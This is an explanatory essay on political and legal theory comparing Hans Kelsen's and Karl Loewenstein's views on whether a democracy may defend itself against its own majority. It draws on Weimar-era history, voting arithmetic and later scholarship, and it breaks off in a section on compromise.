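# Kelsen and Loewenstein on whether a democracy may defend itself against its own majority

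## Who were Kelsen and Loewenstein, and what question divides them?

The question is whether a democracy may defend itself against its own majority. For example, 55 of 100 citizens might vote to end voting. Someone, perhaps a court, a president, an army or the 45 who lost, then has to decide whether the vote takes effect. If it does, the 55 cannot change their minds at a later vote. If it does not, a minority has overruled the majority, in the name of majority rule, on how all other matters are decided.

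Hans Kelsen and Karl Loewenstein were German-speaking jurists who disagreed about whether a democracy may defend itself against its own majority. Much of the later discussion starts from their answers. Kelsen wrote in 1932 that a democracy which asserts itself against the will of the majority has stopped being a democracy. Loewenstein wrote in 1937 that democracies had to restrict the political rights of movements that were using those rights to destroy democracy.

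A simple majority is more than half of the votes, such as 55 of 100. A qualified majority is a required share above one half, such as two thirds, and many constitutions can be amended only with one. A two-thirds rule would stop 55 citizens out of 100 from ending voting, but 67 may want to end it too. Some constitutions therefore contain an unamendable clause, a provision that no majority, however large, may lawfully change.

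The 55 are an anti-democratic majority, since they want to end majority rule itself. An anti-democratic movement may have the same aim but the support of only one voter in ten. The two cases need separate treatment because stopping the 55 always means overruling a majority, while stopping a movement may not.

"Democracy" is harder to define. Kelsen held the procedural view, on which democracy is a method of making decisions, whatever those decisions contain. In a passage that *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that democracy is distinguished by "a specific method of creating and applying the social order", and not by any particular content of that order. On this view, a law that the citizens make by the right method is democratic even if it is foolish or cruel. The difficulty is whether a law that abolishes the method can also be democratic.

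Militant democracy is Loewenstein's term for a democracy that legally restricts the political rights of those who would use them to end it. Scholars define it differently, and the choice of definition can favour one side of the debate. *The Kelsenian Critique* adopts the jurist Otto Pfersmann's definition: a political and legal structure for preserving democracy against people who want to overturn it, from within or from outside, with the help of its own institutions. That wording leaves open whether the structure is itself democratic. Oliver Lepsius, Robert van Ooyen and Frank Schale, who edited Loewenstein's memoirs, *Des Lebens Überfluß* (2025), define it in their introduction as the defence of democracy by undemocratic means, through exceptional and selective limits on democratic rights. Accepting their definition concedes a good part of the argument to Kelsen. The definition that opens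 this paragraph slightly favours Loewenstein, because it still calls the restricting state a democracy.

### The two jurists

Kelsen (1881–1973) came from a Jewish family of modest means in Prague and grew up in Vienna. *The Making of Kelsen's Concept of Democracy* (2026) traces his rise from the last weeks of the First World War, when he was an assistant to the imperial minister of war. In November 1918 Karl Renner, the first chancellor of the new Austrian republic, made him constitutional adviser, and Kelsen's part in drafting the Federal Constitutional Law of 1 October 1920 earned him the title of its architect. From 1919 he also held a chair at the University of Vienna and sat as a judge on the Austrian Constitutional Court. He lost the judgeship in 1930 and moved to the University of Cologne. In 1933 the National Socialist government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents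 from public service, and Kelsen was among the first people Cologne suspended. He went to Switzerland, and in 1940 to the United States.

Kelsen spent eleven years as a judge on a court that could review statutes passed by a parliamentary majority, and he saw no contradiction between that power and democracy. This complicates his reputation among some readers as a man who would let the majority do anything.

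Loewenstein (1891–1973) was ten years younger than Kelsen. He ran a law office in Munich through the 1920s, with the novelist Thomas Mann among his clients, and began to teach at the university only in 1931, as a *Privatdozent*, a lecturer without a chair. The Nazis ended both careers in 1933, and that December he left Europe for a temporary post at Yale. He moved to Amherst College in Massachusetts in 1936 and taught there until he retired in 1961, according to the biographical note and chronology from the Amherst College archives, reprinted in SNAC's *Loewenstein, Karl, 1891-1973*.

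He saw his idea at work during the Second World War, when he served in the US Department of Justice and advised an inter-American committee that helped Latin American governments legislate against fascist organisations. His editors report that he became less supportive of such measures later in life, after watching the anti-communist campaigns of the McCarthy years. They also report that in his main work on constitutions he admitted he had found no solution to the conflict between liberty and security.

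Kelsen and Loewenstein were both of Jewish origin, and both lost German university posts in 1933 and went into exile in America. They also shared more theory than their later reputations suggest. Loewenstein's editors read his 1931 thesis on constitutional amendment as reflecting a procedural understanding of democracy and a strict attachment to constitutional legality. Neither man thought of the people as a single body with a single will. Their disagreement is between two democrats who had watched the Weimar Republic fall.

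### The texts

Kelsen published *Vom Wesen und Wert der Demokratie* ("The Essence and Value of Democracy") as a short essay in 1920 and a much enlarged second edition in 1929. It is his best-known work on democracy, one of sixteen that *The Making of Kelsen's Concept of Democracy* counts between 1920 and 1955. The sentence about the majority comes from a shorter 1932 piece, "Verteidigung der Demokratie" ("Defence of Democracy"). He wrote it for the periodical of the German State Party, a small liberal party whose five deputies voted a year later to let Hitler legislate without parliament.

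Loewenstein's contribution begins with a two-part article published in the *American Political Science Review* in 1935. The first part, *Autocracy Versus Democracy in Contemporary Europe, I* (Loewenstein, 1935), divides the states of Europe into two hostile camps, with Britain, France, the Scandinavian countries, Czechoslovakia and a few others in one, and Russia, Germany, Italy and most of the rest in the other. The phrase "militant democracy" appears in the second part, though many scholars date it to 1937. Cliteur and Rijpkema (2012), in *The Foundations of Militant Democracy*, also give the later date, but they show that Loewenstein had already called for democracy to become militant in the 1935 article.

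Loewenstein published the fuller statement in 1937, again in two parts. *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* described fascism as a technique for taking power under the cover of democratic rights, and *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* reviewed the laws that European states had passed against it. Between the 1935 and 1937 articles, George van den Bergh, a Dutch constitutional lawyer, argued in his inaugural lecture in Amsterdam that a democratic state should not tolerate undemocratic parties. He reached much the same conclusion as Loewenstein on different grounds.

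These dates show that later scholars constructed the debate between Kelsen and Loewenstein. Kelsen's essay came three years before the term "militant democracy" existed, so it cannot be a reply to Loewenstein. Kelsen returned to the subject in America, in books and essays from 1945 to 1955, and held to his position, but *The Kelsenian Critique* observes that he never used the term, even after it had become current. Loewenstein was writing against fascist parties and the governments that tolerated them. Scholars had reason to compare the two men, since their positions conflict, but readers should not expect to find each man's points answered in the other's text.

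### What happened in Germany

Both men were thinking of the Weimar Republic, the German democracy that began in 1918–19 and ended in 1933. It held three elections to its parliament, the Reichstag, in its last eight months.

| Election | Nazi share of the vote | Nazi seats | Communist seats | All seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July 1932 | 37.3% | 230 | 89 | 608 |
| 6 November 1932 | 33.1% | 196 | 100 | 584 |
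| 5 March 1933 | 43.9% | 288 | 81 | 647 |

In July 1932 the Nazis and the Communists, who both openly rejected the parliamentary republic, held 319 of the Reichstag's 608 seats between them. With this majority they could bring down any government, but they could not form one together because each wanted to destroy the other.

The Nazis never won a majority of the votes. President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, at the head of a coalition with the conservative German National People's Party. After the Reichstag building burned in February, Hindenburg signed a decree suspending freedom of speech, of the press and of assembly, and the police arrested thousands of Communists. Even in the March election, held under these conditions, the Nazis needed their conservative allies' 8 per cent of the vote to reach a majority.

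On 23 March 1933 the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which allowed the cabinet to make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. Under the Weimar constitution, two thirds of the deputies present could change any part of it, provided that two thirds of all members attended. The act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only Social Democrats voting against. All 81 Communists were absent because they were in prison, in hiding or abroad, and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats were missing too, many of them for the same reasons. Armed Nazi paramilitaries stood in and around the hall during the vote.

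After 1945 many German scholars thought that a majority had, more or less, abolished the republic. *The Kelsenian Critique* describes a near-consensus that the constitution's neutrality towards its enemies had led to its "suicide", and that Kelsen's theory had contributed. This view has some merit. Most voters in July 1932 chose parties that wanted to end the system, in an election that was violent but still competitive. The 444 votes for the Enabling Act were also more than two thirds of the full 647 deputies, so the government would have had its qualified majority even if every missing deputy had attended and voted no.

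The vote count for the Enabling Act does not show, however, that the 444 deputies who supported it voted freely. More than seventy of them belonged to the Catholic Centre Party, whose deputies voted after Hitler gave them assurances he did not keep, and while his storm troopers stood in the corridors. In July 1932, voters who wanted a soviet republic and voters who wanted Hitler shared no proposal that a majority could have passed. None of the three elections included a vote on whether to end elections. The cabinet decided that on 14 July 1933, when it used its new powers to outlaw every party except the Nazi Party.

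In 1935 Loewenstein described democracy as having "sharpened the dagger" with which it was then stabbed in the back, an image, quoted by Cliteur and Rijpkema, of murder rather than suicide. In his memoirs he emphasized a different cause, writing that Weimar had perished for lack of real republican and democratic forces. On balance, the German case looks like a large minority taking power with the help of allies, an obliging president and a great deal of force. It is a serious case for anyone who thinks about movements that abuse democratic rights, but a poor example of 55 citizens in 100 freely voting to end voting.

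### Three questions in one

People who argue about Kelsen and Loewenstein often treat three questions as one: whether such a defence is still democratic, whether it is right, and whether it works. A yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the others. Suppose a constitutional court declares the vote of the 55 void. One citizen may think the court acted undemocratically and still be grateful that it did. Another may think the ruling was perfectly democratic but useless, because the 55 will come back with soldiers.

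In 1932 Kelsen wrote that a state that defies its majority is no longer a democracy. This is a claim about the word "democracy", and someone could accept it and still want the state to defy its majority. Kelsen did not want that, and in the same essay he told democrats not to resort to dictatorship to save democracy. That is advice about how to act, and it needs its own argument. He said little about results. *The Kelsenian Critique* finds that he never based his opposition to such measures on their effects on democratic institutions, and it gives this as one reason he has few followers today, when much of the research weighs harms and benefits.

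Loewenstein started instead with what militant democracy can achieve. His second article of 1937 opens with a survey of countries, Finland first, meant to illustrate this, and evidence could refute his claim. When he wrote in 1935 that democracy "cannot be blamed" for learning from its enemy, he was claiming that it may do so, and he took for granted that a state that does so remains a democracy.

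The two men also had different opponents in mind. Kelsen's sentence concerns a majority, but the fascists in the democracies that Loewenstein surveyed in the spring of 1937 had much less support. The Belgian fascists had polled a little over ten per cent, the Dutch about eight, and the British had won no seats in the London municipal elections. Most citizens opposed these parties, so Kelsen's sentence alone does not rule out banning them. Any objection he had to such a ban must come from another part of his theory.

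## Why did Kelsen think a democracy may not resist its majority?

Kelsen developed his argument in *The Essence and Value of Democracy* and repeated it in English in *General Theory of Law and State* (1945) and "Foundations of Democracy" (1955). It has six steps, beginning with individual freedom.

1. To be free is to live under one's own will and nobody else's.
2. People who live together need a common order, and it has to bind even those who dislike it. Complete freedom is therefore impossible in society.
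3. What remains possible is to live under an order that agrees with one's own will. People in that position obey the law and still do what they want.
4. People want different things, so no order agrees with everyone's will.
5. Each person's freedom counts for as much as anyone else's, so the best order is the one that contradicts the fewest wills.
6. Deciding by simple majority keeps that number as low as any rule can.

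If all six steps hold, anyone who overrules a majority makes more people unfree than necessary, whatever the majority wanted.

Kelsen did not try to prove the first step. The German constitutional lawyer Horst Dreier, in *Kelsens Demokratietheorie* ("Kelsen's Theory of Democracy"), describes freedom as close to an axiom of the theory. He quotes the protest Kelsen imagined from anyone who has to take orders: the man giving them is a human being like me and my equal, so what right does he have to rule me? Equality enters the argument here, which is why step 5 gives every will the same weight.

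The problem in steps 2 to 4 comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who asked in *The Social Contract* (1762) how people could unite under a common power while each still obeyed only himself. Rousseau held that citizens who lose a vote were mistaken about the general will, the will that aims at the common good. Kelsen thought this an authoritarian idea, since it gives the losers a reason to stop disagreeing. According to Eerik Lagerspetz's *Kelsen on Democracy and Majority Decision* (2017), Kelsen held that a law passed by referendum does restrict the freedom of those who voted against it. Since majority rule always leaves somebody unfree, the number of people it leaves unfree matters.

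### The arithmetic

A stricter rule than majority vote would still leave people under laws they oppose. If every new law needed unanimous consent, nobody would have a new law forced on them, but a single objector could force the old law on everyone who wanted a change.

Suppose changing the law takes q votes out of n. If a proposal passes with exactly q votes, the n − q people who opposed it now live under a law they reject. If it fails by one vote, its q − 1 supporters still live under the old law, which they reject. The rule can therefore leave at most max(q − 1, n − q) people under a law they reject. The results for 100 voters are as follows.

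| Votes needed for a change | Most who can lose when a change passes | Most who can lose when a change fails | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 66 | 33 | 66 |
| 51 (simple majority) | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| 67 (two thirds) | 33 | 66 | 66 |
| 100 (unanimity) | 0 | 99 | 99 |

With 100 voters, a threshold of 50 votes would have the same worst case as 51, but two contradictory laws could both pass. Lagerspetz puts the worst case under simple majority at less than half of the voters, which is right for an odd number of voters, but with 100 a tie leaves exactly half dissatisfied. An unamendable clause is worse than unanimity by this measure, because all 100 citizens may want to repeal it and still have to live under it.

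The calculation treats people who are stuck with an old law the same as people who get a new one they dislike. Kelsen gave an existing constitution no advantage over a proposed change, and readers who think it deserves one will disagree with him here. In 1929 he objected to the two-thirds rule because it lets a minority stop the majority from living according to its own will. He held to this in 1955. *Les fondations de la démocratie*, a French selection from that year's essay, summarises him as ranking the simple majority above both unanimity and a qualified majority.

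Lagerspetz connects Kelsen's argument with a result that the political scientist Douglas Rae proved in 1969, which concerns a voter's chances of getting the outcome they want rather than the worst case. Suppose five voters do not know what they will be voting on or who will side with whom, and all 32 combinations of yes and no votes are equally likely. Under simple majority, the outcome matches a given voter's wish in 22 of the 32 cases. That number falls to 20 if a change needs four votes, and to 17 if it needs all five.

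If 55 of 100 citizens vote to end voting, putting the result into effect leaves 45 people under an order they reject, while blocking it in court leaves 55. Giving way to the majority therefore overrides ten fewer people on the day of the vote, though this count leaves out anyone who later changes their mind.

### Can majority rule destroy the freedom it came from?

The argument depends heavily on what it means for an order to agree with a person's will. Lagerspetz points out that the definition in step 3 counts as free a slave who has taught himself to want nothing but his slavery, and the subjects of a benevolent master who only orders them to do what they already want to do. Kelsen sometimes excluded both cases by adding that free people must also take part in making the law they live under. Lagerspetz finds support in the texts for reading this condition as part of what freedom is, and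 also for reading it as merely a way of getting laws that people agree with.

If agreeing with the government is enough to be free, the 55 who voted for the dictator remain free for as long as they like what he does. But if freedom requires taking part in government, they lose it on the same day as the other 45.

Dreier makes a similar objection. Kelsen derived majority rule from individual freedom, as a makeshift for people who have to live together and cannot agree. Dreier argues that this makeshift must not be turned against the freedom it serves. He regards a majority decision that removes its own basis as the destruction of democracy rather than as the final consequence of majority rule. He was answering Kelsen's remark, made in 1933 and again in 1955, that democracy has the "paradoxical privilege" over autocracy of being able to abolish itself. Dreier concludes that a constitution can,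 without contradicting democratic principles, bar any majority from abolishing democracy. He does not expect much from such clauses, which he compares to thin threads when the coalition against democracy is strong enough.

A defender of Kelsen can reply that somebody has to enforce this limit against what most people say they want. Whoever does so claims to know better than the citizens what their freedom requires, which is the claim Kelsen disliked in Rousseau. This reply is good when people disagree about whether a measure threatens freedom at all, but weaker when the proposal on the ballot is to abolish voting, since a judge needs no special insight into the citizens to see that this would end their part in making the law. Dreier seems to have the stronger argument, at least if freedom includes taking part in making the law.

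### Permanent minorities

Lagerspetz regards permanent minorities as the one serious problem for Kelsen's majority rule. He imagines a community of ten people who decide everything by majority vote. All of them may speak, make proposals and vote, but the same six people win every decision six to four, so the other four's votes never change the result.

The worst-case arithmetic still holds in this example, since each decision contradicts four wills and the limit for ten voters is five. Over 100 decisions the total is 400, whether or not the same people lose each time. If the losses rotated evenly, each person would lose 40 times, but here four people lose 100 times and six never lose. Kelsen counts the wills the law contradicts without considering whose they are, even though he began with the freedom of each individual. Rae's result does not apply here, because it assumes that all patterns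 of votes are equally likely, and in this community the same split recurs on every decision.

The example is plausible. In *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy*, the political theorist Sandrine Baume points out that some groups have no realistic hope of winning because their religion or language sets them apart from the majority. She thinks Kelsen relied too much on the expectation that groups that lose now will win later.

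Kelsen could have answered that the alternatives take away more freedom than they protect. If a decision required seven votes, the four could block every change, and the six would live under laws they reject. Drawing one of the ten ballots at random would give the four their way in about 40 of every 100 decisions, but those 100 decisions would contradict about 480 wills instead of 400. Someone who wants only to keep that total down will reject the random draw, but someone who cares how the losses are distributed may well accept it, and the six steps don't show that this would be a mistake.

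Kelsen replied that majorities in a working parliament tend to compromise, so the law includes some of what the minority wants. Baume thinks he never properly explained why they would compromise. The six in the example can pass whatever they like every year, and they have little reason to offer the four anything.

The objection shows that majority rule can treat people unfairly even when everyone keeps the vote. This doesn't by itself entitle anyone to overrule a majority that wants to end voting. But it shows what the 45 would lose if voting were abolished, because the law would then put them in the position that the four occupy in practice.

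### If nobody can prove what is best

Kelsen also supported majority rule with his relativism, the thesis that human knowledge cannot reach absolute values, so nobody can prove a political opinion right. In *Absolutism and Relativism in Philosophy and Politics*, Kelsen (1948) looked for a parallel between politics and the theory of knowledge and values. He associated autocracy with belief in absolute truth, and democracy with the belief that people can reach only relative truths.

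Kelsen derived majority rule from this. It would be absurd to let everybody vote on the absolute good if one person really knew it, but if no one can know it, he wrote, then to let "a majority of ignorant men decide" is "not the most absurd method", because no individual has the right to force his will on the others. In his view, anyone who enforces an order on unwilling people can justify doing so only by the agreement of the greatest possible number.

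Kelsen thought that the minority's opinion might be correct, since "what is right today may be wrong tomorrow", and that the minority must therefore be free to speak and to become the majority. In 1929 he had compared the belief that majorities are always right with the divine right of kings, and he thought it just as impossible to believe in a divine right of the people.

He ended the 1929 book with the trial of Jesus in the Gospel of John. Pontius Pilate lets the crowd decide whom to release, and it chooses Barabbas, a robber. Kelsen allowed that believers could use this vote as an argument against democracy, but only if they were as certain of their political truth, to be imposed by bloodshed if necessary, as the Son of God was of his. On this view, a court that annuls the decision of the 55 is in a similar position, because its judges would have to know that democracy is better than whatever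 the 55 want to put in its place.

Lagerspetz calls this line of argument a dead end. One problem is that Kelsen used "relativism" for at least four different ideas. Sometimes he meant that moral and political convictions merely express emotions or interests. Elsewhere he meant that every judgment rests on assumptions that nobody can justify, that any judgment may turn out to be mistaken, or that the mind helps to shape what it knows. The first idea is incompatible with the others, which all allow that a judgment can have reasons for and against it.

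An old argument for rule by experts holds that citizens should obey whoever knows most about the common good, just as passengers obey a ship's captain because he knows more about sailing. The impossibility of absolute knowledge does not refute this argument, since passengers obey the captain even though he sometimes gets things wrong. The argument would fail if politics consisted only of emotions and interests, with nothing to know. But then the belief that everyone's opinion deserves equal treatment, which is also a political conviction, would be just another emotion.

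Kelsen's own legal theory makes the difficulty worse. He insisted that an "ought" can follow only from another "ought", never from a statement of fact. The claim that nobody can prove a value is a statement of fact about human knowledge, so it cannot establish that people should tolerate one another. Kelsen was unclear about this as late as 1953, when he described tolerance as the moral principle that underlies a relativistic theory of value or follows from it. If tolerance underlies the theory, he assumed it from the start, and if he thought it followed from the theory, he broke his own rule against deriving an "ought" from a fact.

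Relativism can also lead people away from democracy. Dreier notes that someone who finds all values uncertain may long for a leader to settle matters, or may take a cynical pleasure in watching an autocrat do it. But people with firm convictions can be good democrats. They may accept defeat because they hope to reverse it later, or because they think it prudent to live in peace with people who disagree. Dreier would replace Kelsen's relativism with this sort of prudence.

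Kelsen (1933) conceded part of the point in *Staatsform und Weltanschauung* ("Form of State and World-View"), where he called it a misunderstanding to think that people with a given philosophical outlook must hold the matching political conviction. People are inconsistent, he wrote, and often choose between democracy and autocracy on a passing mood. Even so, Sferrazza Papa (2023), in *Compromised truth*, attributes to Kelsen's main works on democracy the stronger thesis that democratic pluralism and relativism cannot exist without each other, and examines the problems that thesis causes.

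Kelsen's argument is stronger if relativism has a more limited role. Relativism cannot show that people should tolerate each other, but it can remove one excuse for intolerance, the claim that one side knows the absolute truth. The positive reason for tolerance then comes from the premise that all people are free and equal, which Kelsen stated in the same passage of 1948. For readers who already accept that premise, the argument is a sound warning against anyone who claims the right to rule because he is certain.

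Relativism still gives Kelsen no objection to a judge who admits that she cannot prove democracy is best, but who blocks the decision of the 55 simply because she prefers to go on living in a democracy. Under relativism, her preference is as good as theirs. Kelsen can only point out that there are more of them, so his case against her rests on the counting argument and shares its weaknesses.

### What Kelsen wrote in 1932

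Kelsen applied these ideas to a current case in "Defence of Democracy", the essay that gave its title to a later collection of his writings, *Verteidigung der Demokratie* (2006). He wrote that democracy is the form of government that defends itself least against its opponents, and that it seems to have "the tragic fate of having to feed its worst enemy at its own breast". To remain true to itself, he argued, it must tolerate even a movement that aims to destroy it, and must give that movement the same chance to grow as any other. A people may therefore demand the removal of its own rights because someone has persuaded it that those rights are its greatest misfortune. Here he recalled Rousseau's gloomy remark that only a people of gods could govern itself democratically in the long run.

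The duty to tolerate such a movement does not depend on its size. This passage covers even a fascist party with a tenth of the vote, which Kelsen's sentence about majorities does not. Banning a small party contradicts few wills, so counting wills gives it little protection. It is protected instead by the principle that every opinion must have an equal chance to win people over.

Kelsen then asked whether democracy should go beyond defending itself in theory and also defend itself against a people that no longer wants it, even against a majority united only by the wish to destroy it. (Baume's English version has him asking whether to refrain from a theoretical defence, which loses the contrast in the German that Dreier prints.) He replied that to ask the question is already to answer no. He argued that a democracy that tries to resist the will of the majority, let alone by force, has stopped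 being a democracy. Rule by the people cannot last if the people oppose it, and it should not try to. In his view, supporters of democracy must not fall into the fatal contradiction of using dictatorship to save it.

Kelsen ends the essay by writing, in Baume's translation, that "One has to remain faithful to one's flag, even when the ship is sinking." He thought that even as democracy falls, a democrat can still believe that liberty will survive as an idea and will revive more strongly the further it has fallen.

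Kelsen's description of a majority united only in its wish to destroy fits the Nazis and Communists, who together held more than half of the Reichstag's seats after July 1932. It fits his own theory less well. Suppose that 30 citizens out of 100 want one dictatorship, 25 want a different one, and 45 want to keep the republic, and that each group rejects the other two options. The republic contradicts 55 wills, the first dictatorship 70, and the second 75. By the standard in step 5, the republic is the best of the three, even though a majority opposes it. Kelsen's arithmetic works for yes-or-no questions, but a majority of this kind doesn't agree on a single alternative to the republic.

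Kelsen might have replied that such a majority can still make the republic ungovernable, and that no democracy can last long when most of its citizens refuse to support it. That prediction is plausible, but it doesn't show that the 45 should hand power to the 30.

Kelsen had some reason for the hope at the end of the essay. In *Staatsform und Weltanschauung*, he suggested that many of the people calling for dictatorship out of deep conviction would have been liberal democrats in a police state. They would have stood on the barricades for a German republic in 1848, he wrote, and would probably be standing there again in 1948. West Germany did become a democracy in 1949, but only after foreign armies had destroyed the dictatorship. The idea of liberty had survived, but its German supporters could not have restored democracy on their own.

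### A different name, or a wrong act?

A citizen can agree with Kelsen that a state stops being a democracy when its court blocks the vote of the 55, and still be glad that the court blocked it. The state would also have stopped being a democracy if the court had let the vote stand, because it would have held no more elections.

More generally, Lagerspetz denies that a decision binds people morally if and only if they reached it democratically. Sincere democrats may accept the temporary authority of an unelected transitional government if it is committed to establishing full democracy, but they need not accept an elected government committed to suppressing it. On this view, whether a decision is democratic is one consideration among several, and the future of democracy is another.

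Kelsen could answer that the dispute is about more than the word "democracy". He thought that only the agreement of the greatest possible number justifies forcing an order on people who reject it. A state that overrules its majority therefore keeps using force without that justification. This makes "it has stopped being a democracy" an objection, but one no stronger than the premise that nothing else justifies force. Kelsen based that premise on relativism and on equal freedom. Relativism doesn't establish it, and Dreier's argument suggests that concern for freedom sometimes counts against the majority.

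Baume also quotes a practical reply from the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller. Governments may fight their enemies until they come to resemble them, and believe they have preserved democracy when they have destroyed it. Müller takes this to be essentially Kelsen's core objection and considers it a genuine paradox, although he is not himself a sceptic about militant democracy. The argument is strong against what Kelsen was warning about in 1932, when the question, on Dreier's reading, was whether outvoted democrats should aim for some kind of temporary dictatorship. A ruler who has set the majority aside faces no vote that would settle when he must give power back. A court ruling that annuls one decision and leaves next year's election in place is much less dangerous in this respect, even though Kelsen's sentence rules it out too.

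### Why he did not change his mind after 1945

Many jurists and philosophers concluded from the fall of Weimar that a democracy must be able to restrict its enemies. Kelsen did not, although he had lost his post and his country to those enemies. Baume explains this by the place of the question in his theory. She finds four supports for his position:

- relativism, which leaves nobody entitled to decide which opinions may compete;
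- majority rule, whatever the majority decides;
- compromise, which he expected to protect minorities from extreme policies;
- open debate, in which every political conviction has the chance to speak and to compete for support.

Kelsen thought that debate prepares the ground for compromise and gives political emotions an outlet. He did not expect it to bring people closer to the truth, since he did not think politics had a truth to find. In his view, democratic institutions bring the emotions of the masses into the open, where they can dissipate, while an autocracy represses them. On this theory, banning a movement would repress the feelings behind it. Baume thinks this argument is stronger than the other three, each of which has a gap that Kelsen did not close.

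She argues that Kelsen would have had to give up the main foundations of his theory to accept militant democracy. He had also based his position on principle rather than results, so the fall of German democracy in 1933 did not refute it. He had granted in 1932 that democracy might be destroyed, and in 1953 he still wrote that a democracy cannot defend itself by abandoning its own nature.

This account explains well why Kelsen was consistent, but his theory left him more choice than the account suggests. The jurist Gustav Radbruch was also a relativist in the Weimar years and also based democracy on majority decision and tolerance. In 1934, Baume reports, he added that a democratic state should tolerate every opinion except those that claim to be absolute and do not respect the rules of the democratic game. Someone who started from much the same premises as Kelsen could therefore reach a position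 close to Loewenstein's.

Kelsen's own premises also changed. In 1929 he wrote that democracy would still be possible if the power of the state wiped out individual liberty altogether. Dreier shows that by 1955 Kelsen held that "modern democracy cannot be separated from political liberalism" and counted freedom of speech, religion and the press among its essential features. By that definition, a majority that abolishes free speech has ended democracy even if it goes on holding votes, but Kelsen did not conclude that anyone may stop such a majority.

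## What defences did Kelsen leave to a democracy?

Kelsen thought that a democracy may act when its enemies arm themselves. In "What Is Justice?" (1953) he wrote that relativism gives nobody a right to unlimited tolerance. He meant tolerance within a legal order that keeps the peace, forbids everybody to use force and leaves everybody free to express opinions peacefully.

Kelsen held that a democratic government may use force against people who try to overthrow it by force. In the Spanish translation of his essay, *¿Qué es la justicia?* (2016), he adds that the government may take suitable steps to prevent such an attempt, and that this violates neither democracy nor tolerance. But the government may not suppress the peaceful expression of anti-democratic opinions, because in his view tolerating them is what distinguishes a democracy from an autocracy.

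In *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy*, Baume compares Kelsen's position with two models described by the political scientist Cas Mudde and places it with the American one. In that model, the state punishes anti-democratic actions severely but allows all ideas. In the postwar German model, the state also prohibits ideas opposed to the basic principles of the free democratic order.

### Where opinion ends and force begins

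Kelsen admitted that it can be hard to separate spreading certain ideas from preparing a coup. He thought that a democracy could survive only if it found a dividing line, but he did not say how to find one. He also saw a danger in drawing it, presumably that a government may draw it too late and face armed rebels, or too early and punish its critics. He wrote that a democracy should be proud to take this risk, and that "if it cannot endure such danger, it is not worthy of defence". This argument appeals to democrats' pride and will not persuade someone who has judged the danger too great.

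Following the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, Baume calls the distinction between speech and action untenable, especially if it assumes that speech does less harm or that its harm is easier to undo. She mentions the debate about hate speech and points out that opinions hostile to freedom can lead to punishable acts. She argues that Kelsen cannot confine his relativism to opinions if nobody can say where action begins.

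This objection is stronger against other defenders of free speech than against Kelsen. He distinguished peaceful expression from force, not speech from action. An order to a gunman consists of words but is not peaceful expression, and a silent march is an action that uses no force. Kelsen also did not claim that peaceful opinions are harmless, since he had written in 1932 that they might destroy democracy. The practical difficulty remains, but it varies considerably from case to case.

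A speech in favour of dictatorship is a fairly easy case. If a speaker tells a hall full of voters that parliament has failed and one man should rule, Kelsen would protect him, even if he convinced them all. But if the speaker tells them to collect rifles from the cellar and march on parliament tonight, he is preparing an attack, and the police may stop him.

A uniformed party militia is a harder case, because its members may not have attacked anyone yet. Kelsen wrote about parties of this kind in a 1935 report, "La dictature de parti" ("Party Dictatorship"), which *The Origins of the Fragility of Interwar Democracies* (2026) examines. He argued that a party must be capable of military force before it can seize power by force, and that it prepares for this while the democracy still exists. A militia that drills with weapons under a party's command is preparing in this way, so on Kelsen's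 principle the government may disband it. Uniforms without weapons are a less clear case, because the party can call them an expression of conviction, while its opponents may have good reason to fear the men who wear them.

Under this principle, a German government could have disbanded the storm troopers while leaving the Nazis free to publish newspapers and stand for election.

But suppose that deputies who have threatened nobody introduce a bill to abolish elections. They follow the rules of procedure and have 55 votes out of 100. Kelsen's distinction between opinion and force gives the government no reason to stop them. Only a provision in the constitution could hold them up.

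### Institutions that slow a majority down

Kelsen wrote in 1929 that majority rule protects the opposition through basic rights and proportionality. Freedoms of speech, press and assembly let a party that has lost an election keep competing for the next one. A majority that could close opposition newspapers would have much less to fear from the voters.

Such rights protect the minority poorly if the majority can repeal them like any other law. Kelsen accepted that constitutions may require a qualified majority to change their provisions, even though the arithmetic of majority rule counts against it. In the 1929 book he also described how this requirement protects minorities by making their consent necessary for measures that affect certain national, religious or economic interests. A two-thirds rule would force the 55 to win over twelve more people, and some of the 55 may change their minds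 in the time that takes.

Kelsen also favoured proportional representation, which gives each party a share of the seats that matches its share of the votes. Suppose three parties have the support of 40, 35 and 25 per cent of voters in each of 100 districts. If every district elects the candidate with the most votes, the largest party wins all 100 seats and can abolish elections with 40 per cent of the vote. Under proportional representation it wins 40 seats and needs another party's support. This protects a country from a minority of voters with a majority of seats, but not from a majority of voters who agree to end democracy. It also lets small anti-democratic parties into parliament, as in 1928, when the Nazis won twelve seats with less than 3 per cent of the vote.

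Kelsen gave the task of enforcing these safeguards to a constitutional court. The legal theorist Lars Vinx explains why in *Kelsen's Argument for Constitutional Review* (2026), a chapter in a volume edited by Baume and David Ragazzoni. On Kelsen's theory, a statute that parliament has passed by the proper procedure is valid even if its content conflicts with the constitution, and officials will enforce it until a court with the necessary power annuls it. Vinx imagines a constitution that forbids the state to make access to public services depend on religion, and a parliament that passes a law doing so anyway. Without a court that can annul the law, the prohibition would have no practical effect.

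If the 55 ended elections by ordinary statute, a court of this kind could annul the statute where the constitution guarantees elections. If they then found enough votes to remove that guarantee by constitutional amendment, the court would have nothing left to enforce, unless the constitution contained an unamendable clause. The court also needs a legal basis for intervening. Kelsen recommended that lawmakers grant courts the power of review. Vinx stresses that Kelsen did not think courts could claim it just because a written constitution exists, as the US Supreme Court did in 1803.

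Some critics argue that such courts are unnecessary where politicians and citizens are committed to democracy and useless where they are not. Vinx replies that this is an empirical claim that its supporters have to prove, though he does not test it himself. The critics also overlook countries between these extremes. If a majority is hostile to elections but officials and soldiers still obey the courts, a ruling could make a difference.

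### Why would a majority compromise?

Kelsen expected compromise, as well as courts, to protect democracy. He thought that the stronger the minority is, the more politics in a democracy becomes a politics of compromise. In the 1935 report he wrote that democracy may turn into autocracy if one party stops compromising and presents its own interest as the common will.

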